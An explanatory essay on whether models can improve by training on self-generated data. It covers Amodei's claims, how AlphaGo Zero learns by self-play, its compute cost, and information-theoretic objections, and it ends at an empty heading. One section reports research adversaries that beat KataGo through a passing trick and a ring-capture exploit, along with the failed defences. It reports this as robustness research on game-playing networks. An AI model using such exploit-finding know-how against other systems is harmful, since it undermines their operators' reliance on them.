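# Synthetic data and self-play: can a model train itself past its starting ability on a little new information?

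## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Synthetic data is training data that a model or a program produces, whereas ordinary training data records what people wrote or what happened in the world. Self-play is one way to produce it. A model plays a game against copies of itself, or sets tasks for them, and learns from the results. Both ideas are older than today's chatbots, but they became commercially important in the 2020s because the language models behind those chatbots learn from human-written text, which is in limited supply. If a model could improve by training on material it wrote itself, the amount of text on the internet would no longer limit its progress.

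Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argued for this idea in a CNBC interview in spring 2024. He said that "with just a little bit of additional information" it "may be possible to get an infinite data generation engine", as quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *We May be Able to Create an Infinite Data Generation Engine*. His example was AlphaGo, a system from eight years earlier that played the board game Go. He said it had trained against itself "with nothing other than the rules of Go to adjudicate", and that those rules were enough to take it from "no ability at all to smarter than the best human at Go".

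The example Amodei gave CNBC is wrong about how much information came from outside the system. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the 2016 AlphaGo's neural networks for selecting moves and evaluating positions were trained on games by human experts as well as on self-play. That system beat the European champion five games to nil. The program that started from the rules alone was AlphaGo Zero, a successor that the same laboratory, DeepMind, published in 2017. Amodei named the correct program later in 2024, so the mistake does not undermine his argument.

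### How these systems learn

A *model*, in this field, is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights, and training is the process that adjusts them. A language model takes in a stretch of text and returns a probability for every word that might come next. After "two plus two equals", a decent one puts nearly all the probability on "four". (In practice the unit is a token, which is a word or a piece of one.)

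A language model gets most of its knowledge from *pretraining*, in which it predicts each next token in a body of text that runs to trillions of tokens in current systems. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually followed a little more probable. The text supplies the correct tokens, so nobody has to write answers for the model to learn from. The result is a *base model*, which will complete "The capital of France is" correctly but may well follow a user's question with more questions, as a page of exam problems would. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A few thousand questions paired with good answers can be enough to make the base model answer questions.

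*Reinforcement learning* does not use example text. The model makes an attempt, the attempt is given a score called the *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more probable. Suppose a model tries 17 × 24 ten times and gets 408 in three of them. Those three attempts get a reward of 1, the other seven get 0, and the update raises the probability of the steps that led to 408. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that this slows developers down compared with pretraining, because somebody has to design the scoring, whereas in pretraining the next word is already in the text.

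Reinforcement learning changes the model's *policy*, its rule for choosing the next move or word, expressed as probabilities. A Go policy might put 30 per cent on one point near a corner, 10 per cent on another, and spread the rest over the board. A policy can give a right answer some probability long before the model produces that answer. In the same 2023 conversation, Amodei described models learning to add, where the probability of the correct sum climbs from about one in a million to one in a thousand well before the model starts getting sums right. At one in a thousand, a batch of a thousand attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one correct sum (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), compared with about 0.1 per cent at one in a million. A method for picking out correct sums would therefore usually yield a new training example in the first case and almost never in the second.

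The *verifier* is the program, person or model that picks outputs by judging whether they are right or good. For 17 × 24, it compares the answer with 408. For software it might be a set of tests, and for a novel it is presumably a reader. The rules of Go also work as a verifier, since they determine who won. When a fixed program computes the score, the reward is called a *verifiable reward*.

In *self-play*, the model is also its own opponent. For example, a chess program plays both White and Black, the rules determine the winner, and training makes the winner's moves more likely, so the opponent gets stronger as the learner does. A *round* is one cycle of generating data, judging it and training on it.

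*Distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, can look much like self-training. For example, a small model might train on 100,000 solutions that a large one wrote. The small model may improve enormously, but the improvement comes from its teacher. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports Amodei's denial that Anthropic had built Claude 3.5 Sonnet with synthetic data from a more advanced, unreleased model. Had the rumour been true, Sonnet's abilities would not have been evidence that a model can improve itself, because a stronger model would have supplied some of its training data.

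Two more terms help trace where a gain came from. *Seed material* is the data, rules or starting model that generation begins from. The *external signal* is whatever enters the training loop from outside the model, such as answer keys, a program that checks proofs, or human judgements. In Go, the rules are both seed material and an external signal.

### What Amodei has said before and since

Amodei held some version of this view before he spoke to CNBC. In the 2023 interview, he said a data shortage was one practical way progress might stall, but he did not expect it to happen because the world has many sources of data and developers can also generate more. He declined to give details.

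He gave more detail in November 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. He said a model can produce more data of a type that already exists or generate data from scratch, citing AlphaGo Zero for the latter. He added that "reasoning models", which write out a chain of thought before they answer, are in a way another kind of synthetic data, coupled with reinforcement learning. Writing variations on existing text relies on human material throughout, whereas starting from nothing requires a way to judge the output that is as reliable as the rules of Go. Anthropic's own work, as he described it to CNBC, sounded closer to writing variations than to AlphaGo Zero, because he talked about having a model interact with real data to produce additional or different data.

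By February 2026 Amodei was talking mostly about reinforcement learning. He told the investor Nikhil Kamath that much of the data now in use consists of environments, in which a model receives mathematics problems or programming tasks and experiments with solving them (transcript in The Singju Post, 2026). When Kamath suggested that this was synthetic data, Amodei agreed and also called it "trial and error in an environment". He said that "static data" was losing importance to "dynamic data" that the model creates itself.

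The same month he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that reinforcement learning was now scaling the way pretraining had. Other companies, he said, had published results on mathematics contests in which the model's score was log-linear in the length of training, and Anthropic saw the same on a wide variety of tasks. Log-linear means that the score follows a formula like

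score = a + b × log(training)

so that every doubling of the training adds the same number of points. If a tenfold increase takes a model from 40 to 50 per cent on some test, getting to 60 takes another tenfold increase, a hundred times the original amount. That is a promising curve for anyone with a fast-growing budget and a discouraging one for anyone without. Amodei gave no figures for Anthropic's wider set of tasks, so for that part there is only his word. And no test score can follow the formula for ever, since it runs out of road at 100 per cent.

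Patel raised a difficulty that bears on "a little bit of additional information". Companies now build custom environments to teach models to use a web browser, a spreadsheet or the messaging program Slack, and he asked why anyone would need to if the models were going to learn on the fly as people do. Amodei replied that the aim is not to cover every skill. He expects a wide enough range of tasks to produce abilities that carry over to new ones, as happened with text when OpenAI moved from the narrow corpus behind its early model GPT-1 to the broad scrape of the web behind GPT-2. He may be right, but a broad collection of tasks, each with its own scoring method, is a lot more outside information than the rules of a board game. Amodei himself lists the breadth of the data among the few things that matter in training.

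Amodei put the probability of reaching what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90 per cent. His remaining doubt was partly about wars and corporate turmoil, and partly about tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. Patel took this emphasis on verification as a sign that Amodei did not fully believe the models generalise. Amodei answered that he was almost certain even about the hard-to-verify tasks, because models were already generalising substantially to them from verifiable ones. He cited no measurements of this in the exchange.

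### Three claims in one

People tend to use a phrase like "infinite data generation engine" for several claims of very different strength, and they often present evidence for the weakest as if it supported the strongest.

The weakest claim is that a model can exceed its seed material. Testing it requires measuring the model's performance on problems outside its training data, both before and after training. A stronger claim is that a model can do this repeatedly, with each improved model generating the data for the next round of training and no new human examples added. One successful round doesn't establish this, since the first round may produce only the easy gains. The strongest claim is that the process has no limit. No finite experiment could confirm it, but if performance stops improving as the rounds continue, that is evidence against it, at least for that set-up.

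Amodei used the word "infinite" to describe the supply of data. An unlimited supply doesn't guarantee unlimited improvement, since a trivial program can print addition problems forever, but a model that already adds perfectly will learn nothing from them. He has been more careful about ability. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he saw no ceiling below the human level, but that how far above it a system could go probably depends on the domain, and that in some areas the ceiling may be close to what people have already done. One of his examples was speech recognition, where the clarity of the recording limits accuracy. Even Go has a ceiling, since nothing can improve on perfect play. So it seems fair to credit him with the first two claims and to treat the third as something readers might infer from the word "infinite".

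The obvious objection to all three is that a model's output can contain only information the model already has, so training on that output adds nothing new. The data processing inequality, a theorem in information theory, sounds like the same idea, and models trained repeatedly on their own unchecked output do get worse, an effect researchers call model collapse.

### Five questions for every case

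Whether the objection succeeds depends on how a system trains, which varies a great deal. Five questions cover the details that matter.

1. *What came from outside?* This includes the starting model. A loop that begins with a pretrained language model has trillions of tokens of mostly human writing behind it, even if nobody adds a word afterwards.
2. *What did the model generate?* It might be games, answers, proofs, new problems or rewritten text. A thousand rewordings of one page are a different product from a thousand games that nobody has played before.
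3. *What judged it?* A judge can be a set of rules, a program, a person, another model, or nothing at all. It also matters how often the judge is wrong, because training will reinforce whatever gets past it.
4. *How much computation did it take?* If gains are log-linear, a method can work in principle and still be ruinous to continue. The same computation might also have bought as much improvement through ordinary training.
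5. *How far did the gain go before it stopped?* A result means little without the starting score and the test. There is also a difference between a curve that went flat and researchers who ended the run while it was still rising.

Amodei's Go example, with AlphaGo Zero replacing AlphaGo, answers most of these. The rules came from outside the model, the model generated games, and the rules determined who won. The model became stronger than the best human player. Amodei gave no figure for the computation in the remarks quoted by Analytics India Magazine.

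## AlphaGo Zero: a Go player trained from the rules alone

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. A player removes a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo Lee, which had learned partly from human games, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which instead began with random weights and produced all of its training data by playing itself.

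### One round of training

AlphaGo Zero uses a single neural network, which takes as input the current board, the seven previous positions and the colour of the player to move. It outputs a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (361 points and a pass) and a value from −1 (loss) to +1 (win) that estimates the result for the player to move. Before training, neither output gives useful information about the game.

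Before choosing a move, the program runs a *tree search*, which explores possible continuations, rather than simply playing the move with the highest probability. In training, each search consists of 1,600 simulations. A simulation starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position once, and the program includes the value in the running average of every move that led there.

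At each step along the line, the program picks the move a with the largest value of

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through move a so far, and P(a) is the network's probability for that move. N(a) is the number of those simulations, N is the total for all moves in that position, and c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves with a high probability but few trials, and it shrinks as the trials add up.

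Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.5 and move B 0.1, and c is 1. After 100 simulations, A might have had 80, with an average value of 0.10, and B only 9, with an average of 0.30. A's total is then 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16, while B's is 0.30 + 0.1 × 10/10, or 0.40, so the next simulation tries B. If B's average stays near 0.30, B will end up with more simulations than A, although the network gave it only a fifth of A's probability.

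The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how many simulations each move received. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks its move at random in proportion to those counts, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move with the most simulations. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that it occasionally tries even unlikely moves.

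The program plays both colours until both sides pass, one side resigns or the game reaches 722 moves. If nobody has resigned, a fixed rule counts the board and determines the winner. Every position in the game then becomes a training example with two targets: the search probabilities π, and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

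(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

where v is the network's value for the position and p(a) its probability for each move. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If v was 0.2 and the player lost, the penalty is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, compared with 0.64 after a win. The second term, a sum over all moves, is smallest when the network's probabilities equal those from the search. The third has a very small k and discourages large weights, which helps to prevent the network from memorising particular games.

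After every 1,000 updates, the new network plays 400 games against the best network so far. If it wins more than 55 per cent, it replaces that network and generates the next games, in batches of 25,000.

### Why the search is a better teacher than the network

The network learns from a search that relies on the network's own estimates throughout, but the search also applies the rules of Go. Suppose the network gives a high probability to a move that allows the opponent to capture ten stones three moves later. The search can correct this even if the network did not predict the capture, as long as the network gives a low value to the position after it. That position is easier to judge, and the search carries its low value back to the original move. Near the end of a game, some simulations reach a finished board, where the rules give the exact result and the network's estimate is no longer needed.

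So the search probabilities usually favour stronger moves than the network's initial probabilities do. Training then teaches the network to produce, in one evaluation, probabilities close to those the search computed with 1,600 simulations. The next search starts from these better probabilities and improves them again. Each round adds the results of applying the rules, which take computation to obtain, so the improvement doesn't violate information theory.

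Search made the final AlphaGo Zero much stronger. Silver and colleagues measured strength in Elo, a rating scale also used in chess, on which a 200-point lead means a 75 per cent chance of winning. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search. The same network was rated 3,055 when it always played its most probable move without searching. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one in 100,000 games against the version with search.

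The lower rating, which the trained network reached with one evaluation per move and no lookahead, is within 90 points of AlphaGo Fan's 3,144. AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion in 2015, and its search ran on 176 graphics processors. AlphaGo Zero's network had therefore learned a great deal of what its searches found during training. After 40 days, search still played much better than the network alone, so it could still supply better training targets, although a network of fixed size may not be able to learn them all.

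### How strong it became

In the first run, Silver and colleagues trained a network of 20 blocks, each a small stack of layers, for about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero played the exact version that had beaten Lee Sedol, with the same two hours of thinking time per player, and won 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

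The second run used a 40-block network and lasted 40 days, during which the program played 29 million games against itself. The researchers then rated the program in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move.

| Player | Human games in its training? | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | No | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | 3,144 |
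| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero's most informative opponent was AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm and network architecture but started its training from human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero beat it 89–11 in a match with two hours per player. This suggests that starting from human games gave no advantage in the long run and may have been a handicap. However, the match doesn't isolate the effect of human games, because Master also had handcrafted inputs and an older way of evaluating positions.

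A second comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the training data. Silver and colleagues trained a network with the same architecture to predict moves in games played by strong amateurs on the KGS server. In professional games, it picked the professional's move 54.3 per cent of the time, against 49.0 per cent for the self-taught network from the three-day run. But when both played with the same kind of search, the self-taught network was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues write that the human-trained network was also better at predicting who won professional games, but in their table its error is larger, 0.207 against 0.177.

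A network's accuracy at predicting human moves doesn't measure how good those moves are, because correctly predicting a mistake counts as much as correctly predicting a good move. The human-trained network also learned from amateurs, and better games might have made it stronger. But no set of human games would have given it somewhat better moves to learn from after every round, as self-play did for the self-taught network.

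AlphaGo Zero taught itself some of what was already in Go textbooks. Three hours into the first run, it played like a beginner, with both sides rushing to capture stones. By 19 hours it was handling territory and the safety of groups. It rediscovered several *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that professionals study, and later came to prefer variations that nobody had known. It mastered the *ladder*, a zigzag chase that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although this is one of the first things human beginners learn.

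### What people supplied

Amodei's phrase "nothing other than the rules" covers quite a lot. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge of Go that they built into the program, which they define as whatever someone would have to replace before training it on another game.

1. *A perfect simulator of the rules.* For any position it lists the legal moves and produces the board that follows each of them. The search uses it at every step of every simulation.
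2. *Exact scoring.* The program uses the Tromp-Taylor rules, which give a result for any final board. The rules that people play by are not well defined if the players stop before they have settled the boundaries.
3. *The grid.* The input is a 19 × 19 image, and the network is of a kind that researchers had developed for recognising images.
4. *The symmetries.* A Go position means the same when rotated or reflected, so each position yields eight training examples. The colours are also interchangeable, apart from the points White receives as compensation for moving second.

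AlphaGo Zero did not use rules of thumb that earlier programs had relied on, such as a ban on filling in the points that keep a player's own stones safe.

The first item is worth much more than its length suggests. The rules of Go fit on a page, but the program can use the simulator to check how they apply to any position, instantly and without error, as often as it needs. Many tasks with short descriptions have no such simulator. For example, the rules of a courtroom fit in a book, but no program can compute from them how a jury will react to an argument.

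People also made many choices that carry no information about good moves, including the 1,600 simulations, the amount of noise, the 55 per cent threshold and the schedule for slowing down the learning. An optimisation program tuned the search settings using a network from a preliminary run, then tuned them again before the 40-day run. When Silver and colleagues tested different network architectures on the same self-play games, the newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added around 600 more.

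Earlier programs show that the rules alone are not enough to produce a strong Go player. NeuroGo and RLGO also learned by self-play from the same rules as AlphaGo Zero, but neither got beyond a weak amateur level. They used different learning methods, much simpler evaluation functions and less computation.

### The cost in computation

Each simulation requires about one evaluation by the network, so the total for the first run is easy to estimate. Silver and colleagues give no average game length. Assuming 200 moves per game, it comes to

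4.9 million games × 200 moves × 1,600 simulations ≈ 1.6 × 10¹²

or about 1.6 trillion evaluations. An average of 100 moves would halve the figure, and if every game had run to the limit of 722 moves it would be 5.7 trillion, so the order of magnitude is a trillion either way.

Learning from the games took far less computation than generating them. The first run made 700,000 updates on 2,048 positions each, or 1.4 billion positions in all. Even if learning from a position takes three times as much computation as evaluating it, learning used less than 0.3 per cent of the computation spent on playing.

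The three days are also only the elapsed time. At about 0.4 seconds per move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so playing 4.9 million games one after another would take about 4,500 days. To finish in three, roughly 1,500 games must have been running at once. The second run had six times as many games and a network twice as deep, so it needed about 12 times the computation. AlphaGo Zero learned a great deal from a small amount of outside information, but only because DeepMind could pay for the computation.

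Later programs needed much less computation. KataGo, an open-source Go program by David Wu, overtook two earlier open-source programs, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, after training equivalent to 513 days on a single V100 graphics processor. ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against top professionals. Part of the reduction came from building knowledge of Go back into the program. KataGo's network also learns to predict which player will own each point of the board, and its input marks the stones that a ladder can capture, so it doesn't have to learn to detect them.

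### From Go to chess and shogi

AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented in 2018, used one general algorithm to learn chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, training a separate network from scratch for each game. It exceeded the best human players in all three, so the method does not depend on some peculiarity of Go. It also does not need some items on the list, such as rotational symmetry, which chess lacks because pawns move in only one direction.

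In 2020 a further successor, MuZero, replaced the simulator in its search with learned predictions of how the game would develop, though it still took its results from the real game. All of these programs relied on exact feedback about the outcome. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both see the whole board. Some games outside that class need more than self-play from the rules.

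### How far above human play

By 2026 the strongest Go program was KataGo, which had been training for years. That July it played a three-game match in Seoul against Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player. International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin called it impossible, for now, to beat a program in an even game. So he started with a two-stone handicap, worth roughly 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*.

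Shin lost the first game after a mistake in a corner, although his chance of winning had at one stage been above 99 per cent. He won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points. According to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), some analysts had thought he might need as many as six stones. Three games are a small sample, and Shin said he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Still, the match suggests that the gap between the best human and the best program is smaller than many had assumed. Part of the reason may be that people learn from the programs. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought that without ten years of such study even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult.

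Handicap games measure how well KataGo plays in positions that good players normally reach. Another group of researchers had looked for positions outside that range and found that people could beat the program without a handicap.

### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to defeat KataGo. They used much the same loop as AlphaGo Zero, except that the opponent was a frozen copy of KataGo and only the new program, the *adversary*, learned. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights. It began with random weights and would have lost every game against the full-strength KataGo, so it first played early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

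The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass, and so end the game, when the scoring rules put the adversary ahead. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search, after 0.13 per cent as much training as KataGo had received. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbids such passes and trained a new adversary from scratch.

The second adversary exploits a more serious weakness. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still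 won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but the adversary is otherwise a terrible Go player and loses to amateurs far below professional level. This circle should not exist if a single number, such as an Elo rating, captured playing strength.

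People can use the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then, playing without computer assistance, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since repeated the attack on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai, so the weakness isn't limited to one network.

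Millions of games of self-play did not expose this weakness because real training is less thorough than an idealised form of self-play, which converges on a strategy that no opponent can exploit. The data contains only the positions that two copies of the same player steer into, and both copies have the same blind spots. If neither ever tries to surround a ring, no game shows that the ring was in danger. The rules, which act as the verifier, would have correctly scored a game in which a ring was surrounded, but they can score only the games that the players produce.

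### Attempts at repair

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was already under way. People had collected these positions, so they were new information from outside. The change worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023, even though KataGo was running only 32 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks. Its win rate rose again, to 47 per cent at 4,096 simulations per move, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

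Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up with newer networks and two other defences. KataGo's December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of the special training. A new ring attack still beat it in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 simulations and 27 per cent at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. A second, unrelated attack, trained with 6 per cent as much computation as KataGo, got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing and then exploited the rule against repeating a position. It won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations. KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training in February 2024, but another adversary, which used a larger ring, beat the May 2024 network in 56 per cent of games at 65,536 simulations.

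The next defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each version of KataGo learned to beat the adversary it trained against, usually in more than 95 per cent of games. But the last adversary won 42 per cent of its games against the last KataGo at 65,536 simulations. A separate adversary that had played no part in the arms race won 81 per cent at 512 simulations, with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computation, although its success rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096. The defence makes attacks harder, but it doesn't carry over well from one ring to another, even though the variations look much alike to a human player and are about equally easy to handle.

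A third possible cause was the network's architecture. KataGo used a convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local test of whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached the level of top human players, but an adversary with some additional training beat it in 78 per cent of games. Even the original adversary, which had never encountered a transformer, won 2.5 per cent at 512 simulations. This ruled out convolutional networks as the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues think self-play itself is a likely explanation, since playing only against an equal with the same habits may discourage exploration. They haven't proved it, because every superhuman program they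 tested had learned through self-play, and they also leave open the possibility that the cause is deep learning in general.

The problem persisted at the end of 2025, when *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) cited the attacks on KataGo and ELF OpenGo's trouble with ladders as known weaknesses of Go programs. KataGo moved to transformers in mid-2026. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses KataGo, reports that it now plays significantly better with the same number of simulations and misreads complicated fights less often. These improvements are in ordinary play, and because the earlier transformer failed, there is reason not to assume that the new one is immune to new attacks.

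The rules of Go, the same external signal that trained the champion, were also enough to reveal its weakness once its opponent was a program with a different aim instead of a copy of itself. The adversaries had no human games to learn from either, and discovered the ring attack from the rules and access to KataGo. Training against a varied population of opponents might therefore fix the weakness, as Tseng and colleagues suggest, but finding the attacks takes a lot of computation. In their arms race, it took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them.

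## Where the added information comes from

AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and a page of rules, and ended up playing Go better than any person. Two theorems seem to rule out such a gain. Both are correct, so the apparent conflict must come from what they measure.

### The objection in exact form

In information theory, one bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The *mutual information* I(X;W) is the average number of bits that X reveals about W. Suppose W is the result of a fair coin toss and X is a report of the toss that is right 90 per cent of the time. Reading the report reduces a person's uncertainty about the toss from 1 bit to an average of 0.47 bits, so I(X;W) is 0.53 bits.

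The *data processing inequality* covers everything that anyone could compute from X alone. If Y is the output of such a computation, then

I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

A translation of the report, or a thousand pages of commentary on it, would still contain at most 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Mixing in random numbers doesn't help, because they have no connection with the coin. For synthetic data, let W be the world, X the text a developer collected, and Y the text written by a model trained on X. Y cannot contain more information about W than X does.

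The second theorem concerns the length of programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. A very short program can print a million zeros, but for a million coin tosses there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the list itself. If a program f turns x into f(x), then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

where c is a constant that does not depend on x. The proof is simple: run the shortest program for x, feed the result to f, and the combination prints f(x). The term K(f) is there because a program can bring in information of its own. A text generator with an encyclopaedia stored inside it has a large K(f).

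Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, apply these results to AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess. The rules of chess take up a few hundred bytes, the training algorithm is short, and the random numbers used in training can be generated from a short seed. Together, the rules, algorithm and seed form a short program that outputs the trained network. The network's Kolmogorov complexity therefore cannot exceed the length of that program, even though the network has tens of millions of weights.

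Mutual information gives an even lower figure, because it applies only to things that could have turned out differently, and the best move in a chess position is fixed. By this measure, the trained network has 0 bits of information about how to play chess well, the same as a network with random weights.

### What changes when computation is limited

Finzi and colleagues reply that both theorems assume an observer with unlimited computation. Such an observer would gain nothing from AlphaZero's network, because it could play perfectly by running a short program that searches every possible game to its end. No real computer could finish that search, since the work grows exponentially with the size of the board. An observer with limited computation does gain from the network, because it holds the results of a great deal of useful calculation.

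Finzi and colleagues prove the same effect for random number generators. A cryptographic generator might stretch a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed determines all of them, so their entropy in the ordinary sense is at most 256 bits. But if the standard assumptions of cryptography hold, no program with a realistic running time can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. For such a program, the output contains nearly a million bits of randomness. A fixed calculation has therefore increased the information as measured by an observer with limited computing power.

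None of those million bits is worth learning, so a measure of useful information has to separate structure from randomness. Finzi and colleagues start with all the programs that can assign a probability to any possible dataset X within a time limit T. Each program P has two costs. One is its own length |P| in bits. The other is the average number of bits it takes to record the data using the program's predictions, which is small if the program gives high probability to what actually occurs. Let P* be the program with the lowest total,

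|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where E denotes an average over the possible datasets. The two parts of that lowest total are

- *epiplexity*, S_T(X) = |P*|, the length of the best program, which measures structure
- *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], the bits that remain unpredictable even with that program.

If a file holds a million independent bits, each with a 90 per cent chance of being a one, a program that treats ones and zeros as equally likely needs a million bits to record it. A slightly longer program that includes the 90 per cent figure needs only about 469,000. This saves far more bits than the extra code adds, but the program is still tiny, so the file has high time-bounded entropy and very low epiplexity. A large collection of chess games has higher epiplexity, because openings, tactics and players' habits each make the moves a little more predictable, and a program that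 exploits them all has to be long.

The split depends on the time limit. The best program for the million pseudorandom bits would reconstruct the seed and predict every bit if it had unlimited time, but the best program with limited time treats the bits as coin tosses.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate how much information training puts into the weights. Their quick method needs only the loss curve. At each step, the loss is the number of bits the current network needs to record the next piece of data, before it trains on that piece. The estimate is

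S ≈ Σ (loss at step i − loss of the final network on the same data)

which is roughly the area between the loss curve and a horizontal line at its final level.

Suppose a network trains on a million tokens and its loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is a triangle of ½ × 2 × 1,000,000, or a million bits. If the loss instead reaches 3 within the first thousand tokens and stays there, the area is only about a thousand bits, because there was little to learn. If the data are coin tosses, the loss never falls, so the area is zero.

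Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper limit from another, which does not produce an upper limit, and nothing guarantees that a program of the estimated length would run within the time allowed. Their stricter method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify those samples. The quick method is 2 to 10 times faster than the stricter one and usually gives figures several times larger, but the two mostly agree on which datasets contain more structure.

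### Three cellular automata

An *elementary cellular automaton* is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. A rule assigns 0 or 1 to each of the eight combinations of these three values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255. Finzi and colleagues compared three of them by training transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict from a row of 64 cells what the row would be 48 steps later.

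| Rule | Behaviour | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | Falls quickly, then stays flat | Low | Low |
| 30 | Apparently random | Makes no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Patterns that travel and collide | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour's value. After 48 steps, the result is the original row shifted 48 places, and a network learns this shift almost at once. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks could not predict the result at all. Under rule 54, a network that cannot work through all 48 steps can still do well by learning which patterns occur, how fast they move and what happens when they meet.

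The three programs that generated this data differ only in an 8-bit rule number and use the same amount of computation, so neither program length nor computation is enough to predict how much a model can learn from the output. An "infinite data generation engine", in Amodei's phrase, could run rule 30 forever without a model learning anything from it. For synthetic data, Finzi and colleagues recommend avoiding transformations that are easy to reverse, such as rule 15.

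Another experiment with rule 54 compared networks that predicted the row after 64 steps directly with networks that first wrote out intermediate rows. On small compute budgets, direct prediction worked better, and its measured epiplexity rose as the budget grew. Above a certain budget, the networks that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because they had learned the simple rule and could apply it repeatedly, so they no longer needed a collection of facts about patterns. AlphaGo Zero's network does need such a collection, because its search can examine only a small fraction of the possible continuations.

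### Limits of the measure

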